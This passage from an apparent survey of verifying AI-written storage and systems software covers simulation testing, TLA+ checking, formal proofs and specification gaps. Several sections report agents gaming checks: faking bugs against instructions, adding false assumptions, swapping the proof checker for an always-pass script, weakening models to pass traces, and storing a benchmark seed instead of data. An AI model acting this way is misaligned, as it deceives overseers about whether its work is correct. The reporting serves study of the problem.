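Lao proposed a procedure that could meet both conditions. Agents first optimize an engine on every available benchmark. The developers then freeze the engine, and a separate agent writes new workloads designed to make it look slow. Lao would report the frozen engine's speed on those workloads, let the developers improve it where it did badly, and repeat to see whether the gap shrinks. Lao also wants tests on unevenly distributed TPC-H data that the developers have never seen. The results would be more convincing if an independent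 organizer ran the adversarial workloads, as Benson and colleagues suggest.

The choice of average matters in such a test, because a failed assumption may affect only a few queries. Suppose an established database takes one second for each of 100 hidden queries. A synthesized engine runs 99 of them ten times as fast, but falls back to a slow search on the last one, which takes 1,000 seconds. Its geometric mean speedup is still 9.1, although the whole set takes about 1,010 seconds instead of 100.

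## Fault injection and model checking for storage and distributed code

Most of the generated engines described so far only read data, so differential testing suits them. Software that changes data is harder to test because the result also depends on timing. Power can fail between any two writes to disk, a network can lose or delay a message, and two users can change the same record at the same time. The same requests may succeed many times and then fail, so a test has to control the faults and their timing as well as the inputs.

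### A confirmed write that disappears

Crash consistency means that after a crash at any moment, recovery leaves the data in a permitted state. In a durable database, every confirmed change must survive, and every unfinished change must be either fully applied or absent. Linearizability requires each of several simultaneous operations to appear to happen at a single instant between its request and its reply, as if a single copy of the data handled one operation at a time.

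In this short history, a record x starts at 0:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | Client A asks the database to set x to 5 |
| 2 | The database confirms the write |
| 3 | The server loses power and restarts |
| 4 | Client B asks for x |
| 5 | The database returns 0 |

The write must have happened between times 1 and 2, and the read between times 4 and 5, so the read should have returned 5. The likely cause is that the database confirmed the write while the new value was only in memory. If client A had never received a confirmation, either 0 or 5 would be acceptable, because an unconfirmed write may or may not have taken effect. But once any client had read 5, a later read should not return 0 unless a client had changed x again.

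A database can be linearizable without being able to survive a crash, and vice versa. One that keeps everything in a single server's memory may be linearizable, but it loses its data when the power fails. One that saves every change to disk but lets clients read from a copy that has fallen behind survives crashes but returns old values.

### Replaying a crash from its seed

Deterministic simulation testing runs the database's real code in a simulated environment. Willison (2024) quotes an account saying that the developers of FoundationDB, a distributed database, built such a simulator before they wrote the database. The simulator runs all the servers in one single-threaded program with a simulated network. Simulators of this kind usually simulate the clock and the disks too. A random number generator, started from a number called the seed, determines when messages arrive and which machines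 fail. The test checks invariants, statements that must always be true, such as "clients can read every confirmed write". If an invariant fails, developers can rerun the program with the same seed to reproduce the events in the same order.

This helps coding agents, because they can add logging, try a fix and rerun the exact failure. *Closing the verification loop*, by Keles, Menon and colleagues, describes two systems that agents built this way at Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software. The first was a version of the key-value store Redis. Within a few hours the agent had a server that compiled and passed its tests, but many details were subtly wrong. The team added checks one at a time, each prompted by something the earlier checks had missed. They first compared every response with a simple in-memory table, and later simulated faults.

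The second system, Helix, stores streams of messages, as Kafka does. People wrote down its main rules before the agents wrote any code. For example, clients must be able to read every confirmed message, and a change of leader among the servers must not lose writes. Simulation then exposed a fault that the unit tests had missed in the write-ahead log, the file where a system records changes before applying them. The code removed part of the log from memory before saving it to disk. When the simulator made the disk fail at that moment, the code never retried the write, and the data was lost.

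Each component of Helix had to pass 500 seeds, and the team later ran 10 million across all the components. Running that many can expose faults so rare that 500 runs would almost certainly miss them.

Running more seeds won't expose a fault that the simulator can't produce or that breaks no written rule. For example, a simulated disk based on the PostgreSQL developers' misunderstanding of how Linux handles failed writes would have hidden the problem. Keles and colleagues acknowledge that incomplete invariants can produce confidence in incorrect behaviour. They describe individual faults but don't say how many the simulator found or missed.

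Antithesis, a company that sells simulation testing, reports that an employee used agents with its tool to find and verify the "WAL-Reset" database bug in about an hour. The bug was already known and had caused users a lot of trouble, so the result is weaker evidence that agents can find unknown bugs.

### Looking for an order that explains the answers

History checking tests real servers from the outside. Jepsen, the best-known tool, starts a cluster and has several clients send requests at once while it kills servers or cuts network connections. It records when each request started, when it ended and what the client received. A checker such as Knossos or Porcupine then looks for an order of operations that would have produced all the recorded responses. Overlapping operations can go in any order, so ten of them have 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders. Tests therefore tend to use short histories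 or check each record separately.

If no order fits, the history proves there is a fault, but finding one that fits shows only that this run was acceptable. A failure may also be hard to repeat, because real networks never behave exactly the same way twice.

A test that kills only the database program can miss bugs that lose data, because the operating system still holds recently written data in its own memory and can save it afterwards. A database that confirms writes before they reach the disk can pass every such test and still lose data in a power cut.

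Kelly Sommers, who blogs as kellabyte, used Porcupine to test HoloStore, a distributed key-value store that a coding agent wrote. In the blog post *Building A Distributed SQL Database in 30 Days with AI*, Sommers describes having no previous experience with Rust and reviewing the design closely but the code only lightly. Two earlier attempts with Claude Code had failed when servers joined or left the cluster and data had to move between them. The third attempt used OpenAI's Codex.

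The first version took one night. It copied all the data to every server and kept it only in memory, so it had no durability. Later versions added disk storage and recovery, then split the data into ranges that could move while the database was running. That last step took three or four days, and the history tests helped most there. By then the tests covered six situations, including a slow server, many clients competing for one key, a crash during a write, and a server that was killed and restarted. The agent then used existing open-source components to add a distributed SQL layer called HoloFusion.

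Sommers thinks agents can debug their own concurrency faults if they have such tests and can add logging and measurements. But Sommers also expects the database to contain many bugs. The post doesn't give the number of histories checked or faults found.

### Generated systems that nobody crashed

*SPECDB* (Lou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that used Claude Opus 4.7 to generate a complete database for a single workload, the order-processing benchmark TPC-C. The system chooses a design for each part from nine established databases, and agents write, test and connect the parts. The resulting database had 23,779 lines of Rust, about 3 percent of PostgreSQL's line count.

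All the unit and integration tests passed, but the database failed under a realistic load. For example, queries sometimes reported "not found" for rows that other transactions had recently updated. The agents looked up how PostgreSQL avoids such problems and adapted its solutions. They also tried and removed several techniques that made things worse, including one for handling conflicts that aborted about 50 transactions in half an hour. Three rounds of changes failed to speed up one slow transaction, so the system stopped and asked for human help.

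The finished database ran TPC-C for an hour without errors. With ten simulated warehouses, it processed 130 new orders a minute, compared with 128 for PostgreSQL and 127 for MySQL. With one warehouse, all three processed 13. Because the simulated customers pause between orders, these similar rates don't show that the databases are equally fast. Response times are more informative. New orders took an average of 12.3 milliseconds, compared with 13.1 for PostgreSQL, but the slowest 1 percent took at least 66 milliseconds, compared with 19 for PostgreSQL. Lou and colleagues report no crash tests or injected faults, so the hour without errors is evidence about normal simultaneous use but not about durability.

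SpecFS, a generated file system, has the same gap. In *Sharpen the Spec, Cut the Code*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2025) wrote structured descriptions of its 45 modules, from which language models generated about 4,300 lines of C. The descriptions cover what each function requires and guarantees, what each module relies on from the others, and which locks a function must hold to stop two threads from changing the same data at once. A second language model, rather than a proof checker, checks the code against the descriptions.

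Liu and colleagues measured what each part contributed, using the model DeepSeek-V3.1:

| What the model received | Correct ordinary modules (of 40) | Correct thread-safe modules (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of functions | 12 | 0 |
| Also how modules fit together | 40 | 0 |
| Also the locking rules | 40 | 4 |
| Also automatic review and retries | 40 | 5 |

The system has the model write code for a single thread first and add the locks in a second pass, because models struggled to do both at once. SpecFS failed 64 of 754 tests in a standard suite, and Liu and colleagues attribute all 64 failures to features they hadn't implemented. They also state that SpecFS doesn't address crash consistency. They later added ten features, including a journal for crash recovery, but they report no test that crashed SpecFS to see whether the journal worked.

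### Checking every state of a small design

Model checking examines a description of a design instead of running the code. In TLA+, a language for such descriptions, an engineer lists the system's variables, their starting values and the actions that can change them. The description is called a TLA+ model, which has nothing to do with language models. In plain words instead of TLA+ notation, a model of the disappearing write could look like this:

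```
Start:    memory = 0, disk = 0, confirmed = no
Write:    memory becomes 5
Flush:    disk becomes equal to memory
Confirm:  if memory = 5, confirmed becomes yes
Crash:    memory becomes equal to disk
```

The invariant is that if `confirmed` is yes, `memory` must be 5. TLC, the most widely used checker for TLA+, begins at the starting state, tries every possible action, and does the same from each new state it reaches. It would find that the sequence Write, Confirm, Crash violates the invariant. To fix the design, the engineer changes the condition in Confirm to `disk = 5`. Only four states are then reachable, and the invariant holds in all of them.

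Real designs can have billions of states, so engineers usually check a small version, with perhaps three servers and one or two crashes. This check would miss a bug that appears only with a fourth server. P, another language, describes a system as state machines that send each other messages, and its checker tries different orders of events. In either language, a checker can test only the properties someone wrote down, and it doesn't test the model's assumptions, such as the one in the example above that Flush always works.

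The invariant also has to match what the system guarantees. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) points out that MongoDB, a widely used database, can be configured to treat a change as committed when most servers have it in memory, before they save it to disk. Its developers chose this to make writes faster. A check against a textbook durability invariant would report this intended behavior as a bug.

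### Modelling the system or reciting the textbook

Writing a TLA+ model of a large system used to take experts months. *SysMoBench* (Qian Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can write one from the source code. The benchmark covers eleven systems and checks whether a TLA+ model has valid syntax, runs in the TLC model checker, matches recorded behaviour of the real code, and satisfies human-written invariants.

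In 2025, language models wrote good TLA+ models of a simple lock but poor ones of etcd, a distributed key-value store whose servers use the Raft protocol to elect a leader and agree on the order of changes. With a basic agent, only Claude Sonnet 4 produced a TLA+ model of etcd that reached the third check, where it scored 8 percent.

The researchers repeated the test with newer language models and reported the results on the SIGOPS blog in May 2026. Syntax was nearly perfect, but the leading language models averaged only about 46 percent for matching the code and 41 percent for the invariants. Their TLA+ models often described the textbook protocol instead of the actual program. For instance, when one server in the coordination system ZooKeeper changes its vote, the others replace its old vote with the new one. Claude Sonnet's TLA+ model kept both, so an election could count votes that no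 longer existed. It also ignored messages from a newer election round, whereas ZooKeeper moves to the newer round and then processes the message.

Starting from a written description instead of code seems even harder. Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues tested 30 language models on 205 specifications in *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026). At best, 26.6 percent of runs had valid syntax and 8.6 percent passed TLC.

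Agents that can test and revise their work do much better. In July 2026, Specula, a system by many of the same researchers as SysMoBench, scored 100 percent on all four checks for five large systems using Claude Opus 4.8. The same language model scored 82 percent with only standard TLA+ tools.

### Matching the design to the code

Trace checking looks for differences between the code and its design, which can exist even when the design is correct. An engineer or agent adds logging wherever the code performs an action from the TLA+ model, then runs the program and records the events and the values of the variables. TLC checks whether the model permits each recorded step.

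Suppose the code in the earlier example still confirms writes too early and logs Write, Confirm, Flush. The corrected TLA+ model permits Confirm only when `disk` is 5, so the trace fails at its second event. An agent that only has to make traces pass could remove that condition from the model. The trace would then pass, but TLC would find the lost write again, which is why Specula requires both checks.

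The same thing happened with the Raft code in Kudu, a storage system. To match a trace, the agent let a server overwrite the end of its log without any condition. Model checking showed that a delayed message could then erase a committed entry. In the correct version, the server overwrites entries only if they conflict with the leader's.

When a TLA+ model matches the traces but breaks an invariant, Specula tries to reproduce the failure in the real program, to get evidence about the code itself, and saves the result as a test. On 48 open-source systems, Specula found 249 bugs, 207 of them new. The researchers had reported 89 to the developers, who had confirmed 68 and fixed 24. One bug in MongoDB marked the wrong data-migration task as ready, so the database could delete the wrong data. Most of the 48 systems are established ones that agents did not write, but the method works the same way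 on any code. The median cost per system was $57, and the median time was 3.7 hours.

The results depend heavily on the language model. On five of the systems, Specula found 62 bugs with Claude Opus 4.8, 10 with Sonnet 4.6 and none with Haiku 4.5. In six cases, Sonnet faked a bug by putting an illegal state directly into the running program, although its instructions prohibited this. The newsletter Computer Things describes a simpler version of this problem. When model checking exposed a race condition, a fault caused by unlucky timing, an agent would often suggest declaring race conditions acceptable or adding a rule that they never happen.

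Agents can also work from traces without being given any properties to check. In *An AI wrote its own TLA+ invariant* (b-erdem, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both a TLA+ model and an invariant from traces of a small etcd program. TLC then found a violation that matched an open etcd bug. This is a single case, but the bug was reported after Claude's training data ended, so the report can't have been in that data.

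Trace checking covers only what the program did in the recorded runs. In one test described on the SIGOPS blog, the traces did not include one lock operation because the program never performed it. A TLA+ model also leaves out detail. If it represents a log only by its length and the election round of its last entry, trace checking will miss a wrong entry in the middle.

### Proving a design and proving its code

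TLC checks a design for a few servers, while a proof can cover any number. In *TLAPS-Bench*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2026) had agents write proofs about TLA+ models and used a proof checker to verify the proofs. One target was etcd's rule that there is never more than one leader in the same election round.

The rule doesn't mention votes, so the agent had to add two facts: every leader has votes from a majority, and no server votes for two candidates in one round. It proved that both are true at the start and that every action keeps them true. The rule follows because any two majorities overlap. Among five servers, for instance, any two groups of three share at least one server, which can't have voted for both leaders.

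With this approach, agents proved 14 properties of three write-ahead log designs that people had checked extensively with model checkers but never proved. On a benchmark of 70 properties from 12 systems, the best language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, proved 31. Some agents cheated. One added a false assumption, and another replaced the proof checker with a script that always reported success. The researchers now keep the system model and the properties read-only and repeat the final check in a clean environment.

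These proofs apply to the designs, so a program could still save its log in the wrong order, as Helix did, even if its design had been proved correct. Proving the code itself requires a tool such as Verus. Agents completed many of the Verus tasks in *VeruSAGE-Bench*, which includes proofs about IronKV, a key-value store that researchers designed for verification. But Cheng and colleagues point out that such benchmarks supply many of the intermediate steps. Completing those proofs is easier than writing a new storage system and proving that it survives crashes.

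## What a proof covers and what the specification leaves out

Even a complete proof that a storage system survives crashes would establish only what its specification states, under the conditions the proof assumes. The specification can leave out a basic requirement, such as that the system store whatever values it is given. One agent made a key-value store six times as fast by saving the seed that the benchmark used to generate its values instead of the values. A proof could have exposed this only if the specification had included that requirement.

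### The requirement gap and the model gap

*Reality Is the Final Verifier*, by a Berkeley group that includes Ion Stoica, uses this store to distinguish two kinds of omission. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what they have written down. Nobody had written down that the store must keep whatever values its clients send, because it seemed obvious. The model gap is the difference between the conditions that a test or proof assumes and the conditions in real use. ("Model" here means a description of the environment, not a language model.) The benchmark's values followed a formula, unlike a real customer's data.

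Fixing only the benchmark or only the requirements leaves the other gap open. If the developers switch the benchmark to random values but leave the requirements alone, the fake store fails. A new version could still discard any value that the benchmark never reads back without violating any written requirement. If they add the storage requirement but keep the predictable values, the fake store violates the requirement and still passes the benchmark.

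The fake store can also be proved correct if the proof assumes that all input follows the benchmark's formula. A better specification covers arbitrary values: for every key k and value v, if the last write to k stored v, then reading k returns v. No program that keeps only a seed can meet it. An eight-byte seed has 2⁶⁴ possibilities, but a single 100-byte value has 2⁸⁰⁰, so the seed can't determine which value the client sent.

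The better specification still doesn't mention crashes, so a store that keeps everything in memory, and loses it in a crash, meets the specification. If someone adds a durability requirement, the proof may assume that a disk has saved data whenever it reports success, which isn't true of every disk. According to *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, only the people who use the system can decide whether a deleted file should stay deleted after its owner restores a backup.

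Tests also leave an evaluation gap, meaning that code can violate a written requirement in a situation the tests don't include. A sound proof closes this gap. The Berkeley group argues that nobody can certify that the other two gaps are closed for a system in a changing world, although this is possible for small, fixed problems. For example, a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers must output (x + y) mod 256 for each of only 65,536 input pairs. Even then, the certificate doesn't cover the circuit's speed or power use.

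The group proposes a second loop around the agent's own. When people reject something a program does, they work out whether the fault is in the code, the requirements, the assumed environment or the evaluator, then fix that part and run the agent again. For the key-value store, they would add the storage requirement, test with unpredictable values, possibly monitor whether reads match earlier writes, and release the new version to a few users first. Agents can help before release by finding cases where two readings of a requirement lead to different behaviour and asking people which one they want. Adding more AI reviewers helps less, because they work from the same incomplete requirements.

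*The Time Is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (2026), which the Berkeley group cites for the fake store, describes a related remedy. Its system, Jitskit, writes key-value stores and includes an adversarial auditor whose discoveries become extra tests. Jitskit wrote stores for 18 combinations of workload and memory size. All of them passed the tests and were faster than the best of four established systems, by up to 4.6 times. Claude Code on its own either cheated or fell short of Jitskit's performance by a factor of 1.3 to 5.4. The auditor evidently helps, but passing its tests is weaker evidence than a proof.

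### An empty list is sorted

Weak specifications are easiest to see in a small function. Suppose a program has to sort a list of numbers, and the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order:

out[i] ≤ out[j] whenever i < j.

A program that always returns an empty list meets a specification that only requires the output to be in order, because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order. A proof checker would accept the program, which would also run extremely fast. The table shows what happens for the input 3, 1, 3 as the specification gains conditions.

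| Requirement | A wrong output that meets it |
|---|---|
| The output is in ascending order | An empty list |
| It also has the same length as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| It also contains the same values as the input | 1, 1, 3 |
| Each value also appears as often as in the input | None |

The last condition makes the output a rearrangement of the input. For every value v,

count(v, out) = count(v, in).

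Together with ascending order, it permits only the answer 1, 3, 3. Similarly, GenDB-V's losslessness requirement prevents code from discarding stored table data that the query doesn't need.

The repaired specification allows only one correct output for a list of numbers, but it can allow several for a list of records. If a shop sorts its orders by date, two orders from the same day can appear in either sequence, and someone has to decide whether that matters. The specification also permits a program that tries rearrangements one by one until it finds a sorted one. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rearrangements, so at a billion per second the search could take 77 years.

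Some specifications deliberately rule out only one kind of error. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026) reports proofs by AI agents about C code for ML-DSA, a digital signature standard meant to resist quantum computers. The proofs show that if the code accepts a signature, the mathematical definition accepts it too. The reverse doesn't always hold, because the code may run out of memory and reject a valid signature. On its own, this condition would also permit code that rejected every signature. The choice is still sensible because accepting a forgery is usually the worse mistake, but anyone who relies on valid signatures being accepted needs other evidence.

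### Fuzz tests for 123 libraries become specifications

Writing a specification for every library would take a lot of expert time. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a program verification firm, reused existing tests. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") reports that Claude turned fuzz tests into mathematical specifications and wrote proofs for 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries.

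Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. A short program called a harness passes each input to the library. In Python, a harness for a compression library might look like this:

```
def harness(data):
    packed = compress(data)
    assert decompress(packed) == data
```

A fuzzer tries as many values of `data` as time allows, while a proof covers all of them up to a stated size. *Pre-QED* (2026) appears to describe the same project under the name OSS-Verify. The exact property it gives is that the program finishes normally, without a memory error or failed assertion, for every input smaller than 64 MB and for every memory layout and operating system response that the proof's model allows.

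How much a proof establishes depends on the harness. With the harness above, the property includes recovering the original data. If the harness only called `decompress(data)` and ignored the result, proving the same property would show only that the code doesn't crash, and a decompressor that always returned an empty file would satisfy it. *Pre-QED* makes the related criticism that fuzz harnesses may not suit verification.

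The proofs cover compiled machine code for RISC-V, an open processor design, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct. Rocq, an independent proof checker, verifies them. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, but almost none of it needs human review, so reviewers can concentrate on the harness and the description of how the processor and Linux behave.

The work uncovered hundreds of bugs, some of which ordinary testing had missed for years. In one, a counter dropped below its minimum during decompression and could make the program write outside its memory. Another, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Fuzzers rarely try such large inputs because small ones run much faster. Others included a vulnerability in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, and a logic error that let users bypass a limit on file downloads.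 Claude fixed bugs it had found and wrote new proofs for the corrected code.

Anthropic stresses that verified software can still contain errors, because each guarantee covers only particular properties, inputs and assumptions. The study covers single-threaded programs with all their libraries built in, running on RISC-V in a modelled version of Linux. It does not cover multithreaded database servers, or the versions of these libraries that most servers run, which are compiled into different machine code for x86 or Arm processors. RBC-Ukraine gives no price for the work, but Anthropic expects better models and the reuse of proofs to make it much cheaper.

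A memory-safety proof can also be sound without ruling out a serious attack. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes proofs about parts of liblzma, the library behind the xz compression tools. The proof for one function is 183,268 lines long, and people approved every change to the specifications. But the attacker behind the 2024 liblzma backdoor inserted it through the library's release and build files and didn't need a memory error.

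### Signal's encryption down to the machine code

On November 10, 2026, Google DeepMind presented AlphaProof Code, a system of agents that proved security properties of one library, libsignal, which encrypts messages in the Signal app. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) relays DeepMind's account of the four-week project. Researchers and models translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every specification. Agents running Google's Gemini then wrote the proofs in Lean, a language whose checker verifies every step.

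The properties cover how two phones agree on their first key and how they keep changing keys during a conversation. An attacker who steals a current key shouldn't be able to work out old ones, and later key exchanges should lock the attacker out again. Neither property protects someone whose phone the attacker still controls, so the specifications have to define what the attacker can do and for how long.

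Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* explains that the proof has two layers. About 1.2 million lines of Lean cover the protocol's mathematics. Another 5.3 million connect that mathematics to the compiled program, instruction by instruction, on a 64-bit Arm processor. The TLA+ proofs about etcd had no layer connecting them to compiled code.

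The agents flagged one percent of the codebase for people to examine. According to Libnanews' *Signal*, everyone has to trust about 26,000 lines, which contain the specifications and the description of the machine. Those lines are about 0.4 percent of the total, but still a lot of mathematics to read. The proof also assumes that the basic encryption functions work as described, and it doesn't cover the rest of the Signal app.

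An easy way to look for gaps in a specification is to test it on code that is known to be wrong. DeepMind put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of libsignal. In both cases, the system proved that the faulty version was insecure, so the specifications were at least strong enough to exclude those two mistakes. A sorting specification could be tested the same way with a program that always returns an empty list. This test depends on someone knowing which mistakes to try, and DeepMind tried only two.

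The agents found no new flaws in the parts of Signal they verified, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*. DeepMind hasn't disclosed the cost. It says Signal's earlier work on formal verification sped up the project, so other software might take longer.

### Optimizing lean-zip under a standing proof

In lean-zip, agents keep changing the code and have to keep the proof working. The project, led by Kim Morrison, is a version of the zlib compression library in Lean, and ten agents built and proved the original. A presentation by Lean (2026), the project behind the language, includes its main theorem. In simplified notation, it is

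decompress(compress(data, level), limit) = data, if length(data) ≤ limit.

The level sets how much work the program does to compress a file, and the limit is the maximum size of the output. The theorem holds for every file and every level.

Because of this theorem, agents can try risky optimizations without a person inspecting each one. If a change breaks the proof, the project can't accept it until an agent has repaired the code or the proof. A benchmark then shows whether the change made the code faster. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, cites a benchmark on 212 MB of test files. Lean-zip compressed them in 4.57 seconds, 21 percent less than the 5.77 seconds a Rust library took. Other highly optimized libraries were faster, and lean-zip also used more memory.

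The theorem is a strong guarantee against losing data, but it would also hold for a compressor that copied the file unchanged and a decompressor that copied it back. Showing that lean-zip makes files smaller and works with other zlib programs requires separate theorems or tests. The theorem also applies only to files that lean-zip itself compressed, so it doesn't cover opening a damaged or malicious file.

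An outsider tested that case by removing the theorems and having Claude fuzz the library overnight, as kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes the results. The application code had no memory errors in 105 million runs, which is a good result for code written by agents, although Lean prevents most such errors in any program. Claude found two bugs outside what the proofs cover. One was in Lean's runtime, the support code that every Lean program needs, so lean-zip's proofs assume it is correct.

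### Models that write specifications

If specifications are the bottleneck, models might write those too. On CLEVER, a benchmark in which a model writes a specification, a program and proofs in Lean, Claude Code's specifications were arguably valid for 98.8 percent of problems, according to a summary by ScienceToStartup. 81.3 percent also passed the benchmark's own scoring, which requires each specification to be equivalent to a hidden one. A mismatch doesn't always mean that the model was wrong, because reasonable people can disagree about details such as what a function should return for an empty list. But "arguably valid" is a weaker standard because it depends on someone's judgement.

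CLEVER's problems are short functions described in English, but the rules that real software must follow often aren't written anywhere. Anthropic measured how much this matters in a test that Help Net Security covered in December in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). Claude Mythos 5 searched for 21 known bugs, nine of them in SQLite, each of which made the code break one of its own rules. The researchers gave Claude the rule in some trials and had it infer the rule from the code in others.

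| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Code review by an agent | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Fuzzing with a model's help | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

The model could evidently reason about the code once it had the rule, but had much more trouble working out which rule the code should follow. The real difference is somewhat smaller than the table shows, because a rule chosen to match a known bug also gives the model a clue about where to look. Newer models are better at inferring rules. Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15 of the bugs by code review without being given the rules. It may have remembered some of them, since recent models recognized most of the bugs disclosed through 2024 without seeing any code. Mythos 5.2 found five of the nine bugs that no model recognized.

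A wrong specification can also look convincing. *Quantum Cryptography and Autoformalization in Lean* (2026) describes an AI-written version of a protocol in which two people, Alice and Bob, create a shared secret key. The AI-written version computed the key from Alice's and Bob's data combined, although neither of them had both halves. Lean accepts such a definition because it is valid mathematics, but human reviewers noticed that nobody could carry out the protocol.

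### De Moura's case for proof

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean and now works at Amazon Web Services, thinks proof is the right response to the large volume of AI-written code. De Moura has a stake in Lean's success, but the argument isn't specific to Lean. In *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, an interview with Lorica (2026), de Moura points out that Lean is a large program, but that trusting a proof requires trusting only Lean's kernel, the small part that checks each step. Users can also export a proof and run it through other checkers. According to the Lean project's presentation, there are several, written in different programming languages, and disagreement between them can expose a bug that each would miss alone.

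With such a checker, it doesn't matter whether the proof came from an expert, a careless agent or one that was trying to cheat. De Moura describes proofs as guardrails that let AI attempt optimizations that engineers might avoid, as in lean-zip. Formal methods can also help before anyone has proved a whole program correct. De Moura mentions an experiment in which Boris Cherny of Anthropic had Claude apply them to a toolkit for building agents. A few prompts produced 16 proposed code changes to fix bugs and timing faults.

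The main objection is that the checker can't verify that the theorem is the one people wanted. Metz adds in *Cyber Defence*, a New York Times article, that designers can't foresee everything that will happen once people use a program. Someone therefore has to read and judge the specification, which can be slow. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that checking a full cryptographic protocol can mean auditing a thousand lines of Lean, but the company found this much easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand. Claude also sped up the review by building a document that put each Lean statement beside its English version.

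A mismatch of this kind has already occurred in mathematics. OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, together with a version in Lean. According to *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026), researchers who compared the two found that one Lean statement needed a stronger assumption than the written one, so it established a weaker result. They concluded that Lean had checked something different, not that the written proof was wrong.

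Anthropic's FlashProve, a system for proving which language model produced a reply, exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and a running program. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the team doesn't promise that all three match. Someone has to read the Lean statements to check whether they do, and the program that generates the proofs needs an ordinary code audit.

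De Moura accepts much of this objection and expects engineers to spend more time on specifications. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) proposes making approval of the specification a formal step. An automated check first reports contradictions and ambiguities in the specification, and then a person approves it. The agent that writes the code never sees the material used to judge that code.

People still have to read the specification, so its length matters compared with the code they would otherwise review. Lean-zip's main theorem fits in a few lines and doesn't change when agents rewrite the compressor. For a query engine, users already state what they want in SQL, so one definition such as SQLSpec can serve every supported query. Cloud schedulers are harder to specify. A rule that every job must finish by its deadline is easy to write, but a proof can't settle people's disagreements about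 how much delay to accept for a lower bill.

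## Evidence from software in production

Software in production handles requests, data and failures that testers did not choose. Some machine-discovered code has run in production for years, in a widely used programming library and in Google's data centres. The companies involved usually measure the results themselves and publish few details, so outsiders can rarely check the measurements.

### Sorting routines in the C++ standard library

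AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system that predates coding agents, used reinforcement learning, not a language model, to write short programs one processor instruction at a time. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* describes its routines for sorting three, four and five numbers. Larger sorts call such routines trillions of times a day, by the paper's estimate.

One saving came from a step that computes the smallest of A, B and C. An earlier step has already put B and C in order, so B ≤ C and

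min(A, B, C) = min(A, B).

Leaving out C saves one instruction.

Routines this small can be tested completely. Code that only compares and moves numbers treats 3, 1, 2 the same way as 30, 10, 20, so only the relative order of the inputs matters. Five numbers can be ordered in 541 ways, counting ties, and a computer can try them all almost instantly. AlphaDev also sped up a function that decodes numbers in a Google data format, but the correctness test for that function used only 80 inputs, which is much weaker evidence.

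DeepMind's researchers translated the sorting routines into C++ and submitted them to LLVM, a compiler project with its own C++ standard library. The merged change, *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5* (LLVM, 2022), is dated April 8, 2022. During review, a participant pointed out poor results on lists of four items. O'Dwyer (2022) replied that this was a good trade for faster sorting of large lists, but admitted to having only glanced at the code. Other reviewers later approved the change.

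The new routines were up to 70 percent faster on lists of five numbers, but only about 1.7 percent faster on lists of more than 250,000. They also needed the same upkeep as any other code. In 2024 LLVM's developers withdrew a change to the surrounding sort function because it seemed to make sorting small inputs slower, then restored it because it fixed a slowdown on large ones.

### Google's scheduling rule

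AlphaEvolve's best-known production result is a rule for Borg, Google's scheduler. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept another job, even if half its processor cores are idle. Those cores are stranded. The white paper *AlphaEvolve* gives the rule that AlphaEvolve found to reduce this waste. If c is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would use, and m is the share of its free memory, then

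score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m).

Borg prefers machines with higher scores, though it considers other goals too. Here are the scores of three imaginary machines for a job that needs 4 cores and 16 gigabytes:

| Machine | Free cores | Free memory | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| B | 8 | 160 GB | 0.5 | 0.1 | −5.8 |
| C | 40 | 160 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |

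Machine B does worst because the job would leave it with 4 cores and 144 gigabytes, and few jobs need so much memory with so few cores. The last two terms of the formula penalize this kind of imbalance, and the first two favour machines with more room.

AlphaEvolve started from the rule that Borg was already using and scored new versions in a simulator, using past snapshots of Google's workloads and machines. Engineers then tested the best rule on recent data that the search hadn't used. It beat the existing rule, so they released it across all of Google's data centres, where measurements agreed with the simulator. The rule recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity. It had been in use for more than a year when Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* announced the result in May 2025. This production result is stronger evidence than most of the ADRS results, which come from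 simulators alone, but Google published only an average, without a margin of error.

The rule posed little risk to correctness because it only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job. A bad rule could waste capacity, but it couldn't send a job to a machine without enough room.

Google preferred this rule to a deep reinforcement learning approach, in which a neural network would have made the decisions. According to the white paper, the rule performed better and was easier to understand, debug, predict and deploy. An engineer can work out any machine's score by hand, as in the table, and see why Borg chose that machine, though this advantage shrinks as programs grow.

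### Spanner and 6,400 small changes

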